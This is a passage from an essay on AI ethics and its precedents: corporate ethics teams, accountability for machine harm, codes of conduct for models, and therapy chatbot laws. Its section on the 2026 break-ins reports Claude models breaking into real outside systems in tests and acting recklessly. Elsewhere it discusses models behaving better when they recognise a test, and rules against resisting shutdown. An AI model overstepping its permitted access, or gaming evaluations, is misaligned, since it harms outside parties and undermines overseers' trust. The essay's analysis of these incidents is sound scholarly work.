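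The law professor Kimberly Krawiec turned this into an argument against the legal rules themselves in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). A court can easily see whether a company has a code, a training course and a telephone hotline, but it can hardly tell whether these prevent misconduct. A company can therefore buy the visible parts as a kind of insurance. The lawyers and consultants who sell programmes also help decide what counts as a good one, and they gain when the requirements grow. Krawiec expected the rules to produce too little deterrence and a lot of expensive paperwork.

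Her argument explains the survey results well, but it shows only that companies have an incentive to fake compliance and that courts may be fooled. Courts have accepted very few programmes at sentencing, which suggests that they are not fooled often. Prosecutors have more discretion than courts and reveal less about how they use it. Since 2017 the Justice Department has told them to ask whether a programme works in practice. That is the right question, but they usually ask it only after something has gone wrong.

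Ethics washing is the related charge that a company uses the language or offices of ethics to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing its conduct. Decoupling can happen without that motive, for example when a sincere ethics team has no influence.

### Ethics teams at technology companies

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed Silicon Valley employees they called "ethics owners", who were responsible for ethics across a company and had to get other departments to act on it. Three common beliefs made this work harder. Engineers trusted that clever people could work out ethical questions for themselves, and they looked for technical solutions to social problems. Almost everyone also assumed that ethics could go only as far as the market allowed. Nothing forced product teams to take part in an ethics process, so it had to seem useful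 to them.

Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues found similar problems in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They identified three obstacles:

- Product launches took priority, so an ethical concern looked like a delay.
- Companies rewarded what they could measure, and it is hard to measure a harm that did not happen.
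- Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships through which ethics staff got things done.

No procedure obliged anyone to listen to these employees, so they had to rely on persuasion, and they risked their standing whenever they raised a problem. The risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often also the most likely to notice harm to people like themselves.

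Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are, but they fit the older surveys, in which programmes worked better if companies rewarded ethical conduct. The sentencing guidelines also call for much of what these employees lacked, including authority for themselves and incentives for their colleagues. The guidelines could not help them, though, because an unfair or manipulative product often breaks no criminal law.

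### Google and Microsoft

Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019. It had eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and was to meet four times that year, but it would have had no power to stop Google from doing anything. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned, and staff opposition led Google to cancel the council little more than a week after announcing it.

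In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, lost her job in a dispute over a paper. Gebru and her co-authors had warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb biases from their training data and produce fluent text without understanding it. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her.

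Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper ignored recent work on reducing these problems. Reviewers normally make such criticisms, but Google was developing such models and could stop its own researchers from publishing. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, who had co-written the comparison of old and new fairness formulas. It said she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

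Microsoft's case is less clear. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that the company had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply its AI principles to products. The team had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in 2022 reduced it to seven. In a recorded meeting that year, an executive said the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

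But Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full-time. Its ethics headcount had grown, but the team it cut had worked directly with product designers. A company that keeps its rule-writers and cuts a team like this is at greater risk of decoupling, even if its total spending on ethics rises.

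### How ethics teams have fared since 2025

More recent cases follow the same pattern. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That May, the broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews that staff had done to check new features for risks to privacy and to young users. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and leave new and complex ones to people.

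OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026, about 16 months after creating it, and moved its few members to other work. The company called this a routine reorganisation, which may well be true, but routine reorganisations were one of the three obstacles that Ali and colleagues had identified. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows that the personal risk remains, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

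These cases come from a handful of famous companies, and journalists rarely report on a team that succeeds. Stanford HAI's poll of business leaders found slightly more AI-specific governance roles in 2025 than in 2024, so ethics work is not disappearing in general. The cases do show that a company can change or close its own ethics institutions whenever they become inconvenient.

### Anthropic's trust

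Anthropic has tried to make one such institution harder to remove. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's shares. The company set out the arrangement in its filing to go public on 26 October 2026, which Fortune (October 2026) describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

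This gives the trust much more power than the ethics teams at Google or Microsoft had. A board can normally replace the chief executive, so the trust could influence any decision, including whether to release a model. The arrangement also goes further than the defence commission of 1986, which wanted outside directors to oversee ethics but did not ask who would choose them.

However, the trust's power covers only the election of directors. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders have almost no say. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do this without losing that vote. Their control ends only when the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's own power has no end date, but the company's rules allow it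 to be amended.

Even secure legal powers can fail in practice. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Anthropic's trustees would face similar pressure if their directors tried to stop a profitable product, and founders who opposed them would have a majority vote and, probably, the loyalty of many employees.

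### Which lessons from business ethics hold up?

The business ethics scholars Mario Schultz and Peter Seele propose that AI ethics learn from business ethics in five areas: stakeholders, reporting, regulation, education and greenwashing. They accept that business ethics has not made companies behave ethically. The evidence supports some of their lessons much better than others.

Schultz and Seele's proposal on education has the least support. After Enron, bodies that accredit business schools began to demand ethics teaching, and Schultz and Seele suggest the same for computer science, perhaps making ethics a requirement for the degree. This history shows how a subject becomes compulsory, but not that graduates behave better. The ethics staff in the interview studies already knew what was wrong with a product but lacked the authority to change it. A course cannot provide that authority, although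 better-informed colleagues might have been easier to persuade.

Schultz and Seele also want AI companies to consult their stakeholders, meaning everyone who affects the company or is affected by it. The employee surveys partly support this, since concern for outsiders was one mark of a successful programme. But as Schultz and Seele acknowledge, stakeholders want conflicting things, and companies tend to listen to those with money or influence. Google's council failed in a dispute over its membership before it could discuss any products.

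Their case for standard public reporting is stronger, if companies report results. Enron could truthfully have reported that it had a code of ethics. Outsiders would learn more from comparable figures on errors, incidents and tests for bias, which would also be harder to produce for show. Compulsory reporting can also reveal who has power in a company. Anthropic had to explain the limits of its trust because securities law requires a company to tell investors who controls it.

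Research on greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are, offers a practical way to deal with ethics washing. Regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission have published guidance on which environmental claims are deceptive, so they can check a claim without proving a motive. The same approach would work for a specific statement about AI, such as that a company tests every model for racial bias before release, but it would be of little use against a promise to develop AI responsibly, because that promise is too vague to be false.

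The best-supported lesson is that self-regulation needs legal backing. Schultz and Seele overstate one example in writing that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act demanded an ethics officer and a code, but the wider history supports them. General Dynamics opened its ethics office under pressure from its main customer, and the sentencing guidelines gave other companies a financial reason to do the same. The same history also shows the weakness of laws that reward companies for having a programme. Weaver and colleagues found that outside pressure tends to produce the parts of a programme that are easiest to ignore. A regulator of AI companies would therefore learn more by asking how often the ethics staff had delayed or changed a product than by asking whether the company employed any.

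## Which problems of AI ethics are inherited and which are new?

AI ethics inherited most of its topics from computer ethics. The problems most likely to be new come from machines whose makers did not program the harmful behaviour and cannot fully explain it. Older ideas about responsibility still apply to these problems more than people who call them new tend to admit.

### What changed between computer ethics and AI ethics

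Stahl compared the literatures on computer ethics and AI ethics while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The comparison is based on a reading of well-known texts, and Stahl accepts that AI ethics could equally be treated as part of computer ethics.

| | Computer ethics | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Computers, which were easy to recognise in the 1980s | Anything from current machine learning to possible machines with human-like abilities |
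| Topics | Privacy, crime, work, ownership of software, responsibility for errors | Privacy, bias, opacity, work, safety, warfare, responsibility for errors |
| Theory | Mainly theories of duty, consequences and virtue | Mainly short lists of principles, along with human rights law |
| Proposed solutions | Professional standards, education, careful design | Legislation and new regulators, education, careful design |
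| Social impact | A mostly academic field with some influence on data and copyright law | A public debate that includes companies, journalists and governments |

The topics have changed least. In 1985 the editor of a journal issue on computer ethics expected the field's central question to be about computers replacing people, especially in tasks that require judgement. A book on AI ethics could open with the same question today. Stahl thought that another big topic, the ownership of digital works, had been partly resolved because subscription services such as Netflix satisfied both audiences and producers. The dispute reopened when companies trained AI models on books and pictures without asking permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate websites. The topics therefore look even more stable now than they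 did to Stahl.

The larger differences are in who takes part and what they propose. Computer ethicists hoped that programmers would become a profession with its own standards, while people in AI ethics more often ask for legislation. Computer ethicists also kept asking whether anyone needed their field, whereas most writers on AI ethics take the importance of AI for granted. These differences support the claim that the public and political side of AI ethics is new, but they are little evidence of whether the moral problems are new.

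Problems can change even when the headings they are listed under stay the same. "Responsibility for errors" would appear on both lists even if the errors had changed completely.

### Müller's old and new issues

Müller classes surveillance, news and dating as old issues that took on a new quality through digital technology. He lists automated weapons, search engines, automated decision-making and existential risk from AI as issues that "did not exist at all" before.

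An old issue can change when laws lose their force, as some did in the digital era although nobody repealed or amended them. The law that protects the privacy of letters, for example, often does not protect email, and press law often does not cover online publications. People may still agree on the old value even though the rule that protected it no longer applies to what they do.

His examples of entirely new issues are less convincing. Land mines already killed without anyone choosing the victim, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines partly because either a soldier or a child can set them off. Search engines raise the question of who decides what people find first, but American regulators had restricted biased rankings in airline reservation systems in 1984, fourteen years before Google was founded. The admissions program at St George's was making automated decisions by 1982, and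 lenders were scoring borrowers by formula before that.

Existential risk from AI is the strongest of his four examples. Nuclear weapons had already made people fear that a technology could destroy humanity, and Wiener had warned in 1960 about machines with the wrong purpose. But an AI system that pursued a badly chosen goal with great skill might find ways around the people trying to stop it. A bomb can't do this, so nuclear safety offers no model for preventing it.

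Müller's second list seems to sort technologies more than moral problems. The disruption thesis provides a more useful test because it is the claim that earlier practice gives no adequate model. Checking it requires finding the nearest precedent and seeing where it fails.

### Where the nearest precedents fail

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. They make a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the weights how the model will behave. Samuel's checkers program also learned, but it had so few weights that a person could inspect them all.

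Medicine is the nearest precedent for using something that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and drug regulators still rely more on trials than on explanations. AI developers also test what they cannot explain, but the precedent fails because a drug does not respond to signs that it is in a trial. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) warns that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected tests and lowered their emissions, but only because engineers had programmed them to cheat. A model could learn to do this in training without anyone intending it, so good test results alone cannot rule it out. This is one of the best arguments for the disruption thesis.

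The spread of AI into every field at once has closer precedents. Anderson (2023), in *Rare Opportunity or History Revisited?*, compares AI with the telegraph, which people in the nineteenth century saw as a layer that would sit on top of other technologies and improve them all. Some expected it to bring world peace. Others worried about high prices, who would receive news first and the poorly paid boys who delivered the messages. Within a few decades Western Union monopolised the American network, which led to calls for the government to take it over. Much of this resembles criticism of today's AI companies.

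The telegraph, however, carried messages people had written, while an AI model also produces judgements. If many employers use the same model to screen applicants, one flaw can shut a person out of all those jobs. Credit scores already create this problem, since most American lenders rely on scores from one company. Congress responded in 1970 with a law that lets people see and dispute the records behind a lender's decision. That remedy works less well for a large AI model, because there may be no single record to correct. Still, this is a difference of degree, and regulators could deal with much of it by testing widely used models and limiting monopolies.

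Software that acts for long periods without supervision has a precedent in shipping. Before the telegraph, a shipowner might not hear from a captain for months. The law held owners responsible for many of the captain's acts, and captains behaved partly because they could lose their pay, their reputation or their freedom. A company can likewise be held responsible for what its software does, but nobody can fine or imprison a model. An AI system may also do more in an hour than a person can check in a day, and it can run in many copies. Around 700 OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

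A person assigned to supervise an AI system may be blamed for events that nobody could have stopped in time. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to AIhub, a website about AI research, these supervisors also correct the system's mistakes all day, and others then credit the machine with being reliable.

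### Who is responsible when a machine causes harm?

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that people were becoming less accountable for harm as they handed more work to computers. She identified four barriers to accountability:

1. Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that nobody seems responsible for the result.
2. Bugs: if people regard errors in software as inevitable, they treat the resulting harm as bad luck.
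3. The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine, which ends the search for a person at fault.
4. Ownership without liability: companies claim all the rights of owners over their software but refuse to answer for the damage it does.

One of her main cases was the Therac-25, a Canadian machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died of their injuries. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry. The program registered only part of the correction, so the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not properly explain, and the operator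 could resume treatment by pressing one key.

Many other people had made the programmer's error dangerous. An earlier model had a similar fault that hurt nobody, because separate safety circuits shut the machine down. The manufacturer left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Its safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure. After the first accident in Tyler, the company's engineers told the hospital that the machine could not have given an overdose. After a second patient was injured, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator reproduced the fault.

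This history supports Nissenbaum's first three barriers. Blaming the deaths on a bug or on the computer would be misleading, since the manufacturer could have prevented them without writing a perfect program. The fourth barrier fits less well, because the manufacturer settled lawsuits over the accidents. It applies better to ordinary software, whose licences usually disclaim any responsibility for damage.

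Nissenbaum thought that several people can each be fully at fault, so the number involved excuses none of them. She also separated accountability from compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists her among the writers who stress answerability, the duty to explain what one did. Compensation does not require such an explanation, since an insurer can pay a victim without one.

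Nissenbaum's proposals included clear standards of care for programmers and strict liability for consumer software, which would make producers pay for harm from defects even if they had been careful. Almost thirty years later, a European directive of 2024 adopted strict liability for software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, reconsidered the four barriers as they apply to machine learning. The problem of many hands has grown. One company may prepare the data, another train the model and a third build a product with it. The third company could correct a bias in the model if it knew about it, but the others may keep the necessary information secret. Bugs have also become harder to identify, because a model that is wrong in 2% of cases may be working as its makers expected.

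The philosopher Andreas Matthias went further in 2004 and argued that learning machines open a "responsibility gap" that no traditional idea of responsibility can close. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that learns from experience develops behaviour that its maker could not have predicted and its operator cannot fully control.
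3. Holding either of them responsible would therefore be unjust, although the machine is not a suitable party to blame.
4. Society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

The first step is too strong. People who keep dangerous animals often have to pay for injuries they could not have predicted in detail. A maker who knows a machine is unpredictable can also be at fault for releasing it or failing to limit what it can reach. Matthias's argument works better for blame than for compensation, because a legal duty to pay does not show that someone did anything wrong.

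### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are a good test of both accounts. In four cases, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside firm. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic ran the models without the cyber safeguards it includes in its products, which is normal in such tests. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

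This was therefore a problem of many hands, and the misconfiguration could easily have been blamed as a bug. Anthropic's first report, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September the company corrected this account, concluding that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A misconfiguration also cannot explain a separate incident in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

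Anthropic could fairly be accused of using the computer as a scapegoat if the inquiry had stopped at calling the model reckless, but it also found a human decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. One version practised on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and was rewarded for accepting failure. The other did not, and it did slightly worse on tests of its conduct. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks that leaving those tasks out was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse. Weighing safety against convenience is an ordinary engineering decision, and Nissenbaum's account covers it well.

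Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the models' biased reasoning, which fits Matthias's account. Engineers could find the Therac-25's error in its program, but there was no faulty line to find in Claude. Investigators could still learn something about what caused a model's behaviour by restarting it from a chosen point in the record, changing the evidence in front of it and seeing whether it acted differently. In the most serious case, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference until the evidence became unambiguous. Joe Collier had used a similar method to learn how the St George's program treated race and sex, changing an entry and running the program again.

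Matthias was also thinking of machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Today's large models do most of their learning before release, so their makers can test the finished product. Anthropic's tests did not predict these incidents, partly because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. But the company had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour, so it could have foreseen the kind of harm, if not the details, which is often all that negligence law requires.

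The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Matthias claimed. A real gap would exist if a developer took every known precaution and its model then caused a kind of harm that nobody had imagined. Even this case resembles an unknown side effect of a carefully tested drug, for which a fund can compensate patients although no one deserves blame.

Accountability in Nissenbaum's sense also depends on who investigates. Anthropic carried out this assessment itself and searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases. It has also agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to records and to employees, who may share confidential information. The hospitals that used the Therac-25 had no access to the manufacturer's records. But Anthropic agreed voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

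### A code of conduct for the machine

Professional codes set rules for people, but AI companies now write codes for their models. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 for the models it builds itself. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes red lines that neither users nor business customers can override. The models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or resist shutdown. They must keep their reasoning visible and may not expand the goals they are given. If they hand work to other AI systems, those systems must follow rules at least as strict. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

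The nearest precedent is a company's code for its employees, but the comparison fails because employees have their own conscience and can refuse an order, resign or blow the whistle. In its draft, Microsoft asks its models for much more obedience. This is reasonable because a model that overrode its instructions whenever it judged them immoral would be dangerous if its judgement were wrong, and every copy could make the same mistake. But it also weakens the protection against bad instructions. The red lines have to prevent harm that an employee's conscience might otherwise prevent, and Microsoft decides where they go after a six-week public consultation.

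Codes for machines have one clear advantage over codes for people, because a developer can train a model on a code and then test the model in thousands of situations. A company can only hope that its staff will read and remember a code, and showing people the ACM code made no measurable difference in the experiment by McNamara and colleagues. Starting in 2027, Microsoft plans to train and test models using a revised version of its draft. The evidence so far does not suggest that such training is enough. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is the best-known document of this kind, and Claude models still broke into outside systems.

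Such a code is therefore better understood as a company's published specification for its product than as an ethics for a new kind of professional. Outsiders can compare the specification with what the model does. But the company still needs rules for itself, because a rule that a model must accept shutdown does not settle what Microsoft owes the public if the model resists.

Writing values into technology is also an old practice. Airline reservation systems favoured certain flights long ago. But a company now has to decide how one product should respond to almost any moral question a user might raise. Microsoft, for instance, asked the public how a model should deal with a person in a sensitive state. Churches, schools and broadcasters have long had to decide such things, but none of them held a separate private conversation with each member of its audience.

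### Can people owe anything to an AI system?

Microsoft and Anthropic disagree about whether their models could matter morally for their own sake. BNN Bloomberg reports that Anthropic describes itself in its constitution as "deeply uncertain" about this, while Microsoft states in its draft that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic also apologises to Claude in its constitution for any harm it may be doing, in case Claude can be harmed.

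Philosophers asked whether machines could be conscious long before any company needed a policy on it. In 1964 Hilary Putnam argued that whether robots are conscious calls for a decision rather than a discovery. The difference now is that companies have products that talk about feelings, and customers who may believe them. An essay from Brookings, an American think tank, argues that society should settle the moral status of AI models before it comes to depend on their labour, because afterwards may be too late. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks it is more dangerous to take the idea of conscious AI seriously. He fears that doing so will feed delusions and dependence and complicate existing struggles for rights, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*. Those harms would not be evidence that AI models lack consciousness.

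If any moral problem of AI lacks an adequate precedent, it is probably whether an AI system itself deserves moral consideration. The nearest precedent is the treatment of animals. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 without a theory of consciousness. People could infer that an ox feels pain because it has nerves like theirs and reacts as they do without having been taught to. This reasoning fails for a language model, which learns to write about feelings from human texts and whose maker can train it to claim or deny having them. Its statements are therefore poor evidence either way. Experience with animals also gives no guidance on whether a thousand copies of a model would count as one being or a thousand.

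Legal personhood is a separate matter, although people often confuse the two. Companies have long been legal persons because this makes it easier for them to own property, sign contracts and be sued, though nobody thinks they feel pain. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of possible legal solutions for autonomous robots, including a special legal status. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, casts doubt on whether robots have the autonomy that the proposal assumed. A practical objection is that robots, unlike companies, would have no assets to pay victims and no directors for a court to punish unless somebody provided them. A robot's maker could also name the robot as the party at fault, which would give legal backing to the scapegoating of computers that Nissenbaum described.

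## How should AI ethics be organised in the light of this history?

People who already know a field, such as medicine or teaching, are usually the best judges of how AI should be used in it. But they often cannot inspect an AI system or refuse to work with one, so they need support from regulators and outside reviewers. Licensing AI engineers or creating a separate occupation of AI ethicists would probably achieve less, because engineers and ethicists seldom decide what their company sells.

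### Does treating AI as new weaken older rules?

Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that AI ethics can undermine standards that already protect people:

1. Fields such as medicine, journalism and mental health care have norms of good practice. People developed many of them after something had gone wrong.
2. AI developers often treat a task as a general problem of prediction, whatever the field, and so never engage with its norms.
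3. Many people in AI ethics treat AI as a moral territory of its own and write new principles, virtues and standards for it.
4. If AI is a separate territory, a field's norms lie outside it. Developers can then regard those norms as optional until somebody makes a case for extending them to AI.
5. AI ethics can therefore contribute, without meaning to, to the neglect of norms that were worth keeping.

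Mussgnug builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, who also identified the four barriers to accountability. Nissenbaum thought the usual distinction between public and private information fails to explain what people object to. A patient tells a doctor about an illness, and the doctor may tell a specialist. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the patient will feel betrayed, although the information is the same. In Nissenbaum's theory, each social setting has its own norms about who may pass information to whom and on what terms, and people object when those norms are broken.

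In Nissenbaum's theory, a technology that breaks such norms is suspect but not necessarily wrong. Its supporters can justify it by showing that it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice. In a hospital, for example, they might show that sharing records more widely leads to better treatment.

Mussgnug extends the theory from norms about information to all the standards of a field, including its methods. Economists who measure poverty are expected to explain what they count as poverty and test whether their measure is sound. Machine-learning researchers now estimate poverty cheaply from satellite images and mobile phone data, but Mussgnug reports that they commonly skip these steps, and that their models can underestimate extreme poverty. A village that lost aid because of such an estimate might be unable to find out why. Developers could learn how to validate a poverty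 index from economists' textbooks, but not from a general principle of fairness.

Mussgnug even criticises researchers who "translate" such methods from the social sciences to AI, and calls this "moral Columbusing", after Columbus's claim to have discovered land where people already lived. Developers learn the same method whether or not it is called a translation, but the label affects who has to justify what. Developers who are measuring poverty already have to justify ignoring the standards for measuring it, whereas if those standards belong to another field, somebody first has to persuade the developers to adopt them.

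The fourth step is the weakest. Mussgnug shows that developers break norms and that some ethicists treat AI as separate, but not that one causes the other. Companies often have simpler reasons to break norms, such as the money they can make from users' data. AI ethics may give them an excuse, but they would still have those reasons without it. One of Mussgnug's examples is Crisis Text Line, a charity that gave conversation data to a for-profit company it had spun off. The charity already worked in crisis support, so it can hardly have thought of confidentiality as another field's norm.

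Mussgnug also lists the EU's AI Act among the attempts to write new rules for every field at once, and cites Britain's 2024 framework, which focuses on how people use AI, as a sign of progress. The two differ less than this suggests, because much of the EU's list of high-risk systems is organised by field, such as hiring, education and credit, and for medical devices the act builds on existing safety law.

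### Unjust norms and models with many uses

Old norms can be unjust, and a presumption in their favour protects the unjust ones too. American psychiatrists, for example, classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Mussgnug replies that developers should respect existing norms but may break one, or even build a system to change one, if they first explain what is wrong with it.

This is a sensible demand to make of a start-up that has never treated a patient. It is less helpful to people who have good reasons to reject a norm but no say in the field. Gay activists had to disrupt psychiatrists' meetings before the psychiatrists listened. Nissenbaum's test gives the right answer in that case, because diagnosing homosexuality as a disorder did nothing for anyone's health, but it works badly where people disagree about the purpose. For example, two people who want different things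 from border control will also disagree about whether face recognition serves its purpose.

Another worry is that an ethics based on existing norms can only describe what people already do. Mussgnug answers that such an ethics can still condemn a practice, but takes more of its standards from a field's experience and fewer from philosophers. This is fair, but a field's norms sometimes conflict, and its members then need some further reason to choose between them.

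General-purpose models raise a harder problem, because the same chatbot may act as a tutor, a legal assistant and a confidant in one afternoon, and it is unclear whose norms apply. Mussgnug says that all of them do, just as someone who teaches, goes to church and visits friends has to adapt to each setting and follow its norms. Developers could train a model to adapt, build separate versions for separate fields, or prohibit some uses.

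This puts the responsibility in the right place, but it depends on the model detecting which setting it is in. Someone who types "I want to die" may be in danger, writing a novel or quoting a song. A therapist would usually know which from the appointment. Crisis lines offer a partial precedent, because their staff also talk to strangers and learn to ask directly about suicide. But a company still has to decide what its chatbot should do when the answer is unclear, for millions of users who never contacted a crisis line.

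Mussgnug's approach also helps little with problems that arise before a model is used in any field. Hospitals and schools have no norms for finding out whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Mussgnug leaves out artificial general intelligence, which might require new moral thinking, because most work on AI concerns systems for specific tasks. This limit is reasonable for a paper about poverty estimates and diagnostic tools, but it means the argument supports the continuity thesis for uses of AI and not for everything about the models themselves.

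### What therapists owe their clients

A company with a therapy chatbot can do some of a therapist's work without most of a therapist's duties. The table compares the two in the United States, excluding the special laws states have passed since 2025.

| Duty | Human therapist | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Needs a degree, supervised practice and usually an exam to get a licence | Needs no qualification |
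| Confidentiality | Must keep what clients say secret, with a few exceptions | Is bound mainly by its own privacy policy and general consumer law |
| Danger | Must assess the risk of suicide, and in many states must act to protect someone a client threatens | Has no specific duty |
| Boundaries | May not have a sexual relationship with a client | May offer romantic role-play |
| Ending treatment | Should prepare the client and suggest alternatives | May change or close the product |
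| Accountability | Can lose the licence or face a malpractice suit | Can face ordinary lawsuits, but has no licence to lose |

Confidentiality has caused the most obvious trouble. Mussgnug cites a 2022 report in which the Mozilla Foundation, an internet advocacy group, called the practices of mental health apps a "data harvesting bonanza". General consumer law offers some protection. In 2023 BetterHelp, which connects clients with human therapists online, agreed to pay $7.8 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private. But that case relied heavily on the broken promise, whereas a therapist has a duty to keep a client's secrets even without promising to.

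Mussgnug also worries about people using chatbots to diagnose themselves. Professionals rule out alternatives one by one and consider how a label may affect the patient. People who have already diagnosed themselves may visit a professional only for confirmation and medication. Mussgnug argues that machine learning lacks the awareness needed for diagnosis because it works purely from statistical correlation. This is less convincing for chatbots that can ask follow-up questions and consider alternatives. A better reason for concern is that nobody has to answer for a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, which would be true even if the chatbot were usually right.

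### Illinois and the laws that followed

In August 2025, Illinois applied the licensing rule to AI. Under the General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

The act also limits how therapists may use AI. They may use it to schedule appointments, send bills and keep notes, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Before using AI on a recorded session, they must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get written consent that is separate from any general terms of use.

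Almost fifty years before Illinois banned AI therapy, Joseph Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of psychotherapy even if they could do it well. The Illinois ban's stated purpose is instead to make sure that clients get qualified help. Evidence that a chatbot was safe and effective would therefore weaken the case for the ban, but it would not have changed Weizenbaum's mind.

A randomised trial published by researchers at Dartmouth College in 2025 provides some such evidence. It tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults, and those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and staff monitored the conversations. But many people cannot get a therapist, and the Illinois act would forbid a licensed professional to offer clients such a chatbot even under close supervision.

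The act also has gaps. It exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so the maker of a general chatbot or a "wellness" app can argue that the ban does not apply. Its confidentiality rule covers only what people tell licensed professionals, so it does not protect what they tell an unlicensed chatbot, even though confidentiality is the norm that such products most often break.

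In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Travis Gilly of the Real Safety AI Foundation points to another gap. Because the definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, the consent rules apply to psychiatric nurses but not to psychiatrists. Clients have the same interest in knowing about a recording in both cases, so the exemption is hard to defend.

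The law also had an economic purpose. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) quotes an official description that mentions "protecting the jobs" of the state's mental health professionals alongside protecting patients. Engineers once defended their ban on price competition on safety grounds, and here too a profession's norms can serve both its members and its clients. Mussgnug's presumption in favour of established norms gives no way to tell these motives apart.

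Other states chose different parts of a therapist's duties. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide published by an app company, compares them:

- **Nevada** forbids companies to present an AI system as a therapist or doctor, or to offer one specifically programmed to provide professional mental health care. Fines go up to $15,000.
- **Utah** allows mental health chatbots. They must identify themselves as AI before use, after seven days' absence and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements.
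- **Tennessee** only forbids companies to advertise or represent AI as a qualified mental health professional.
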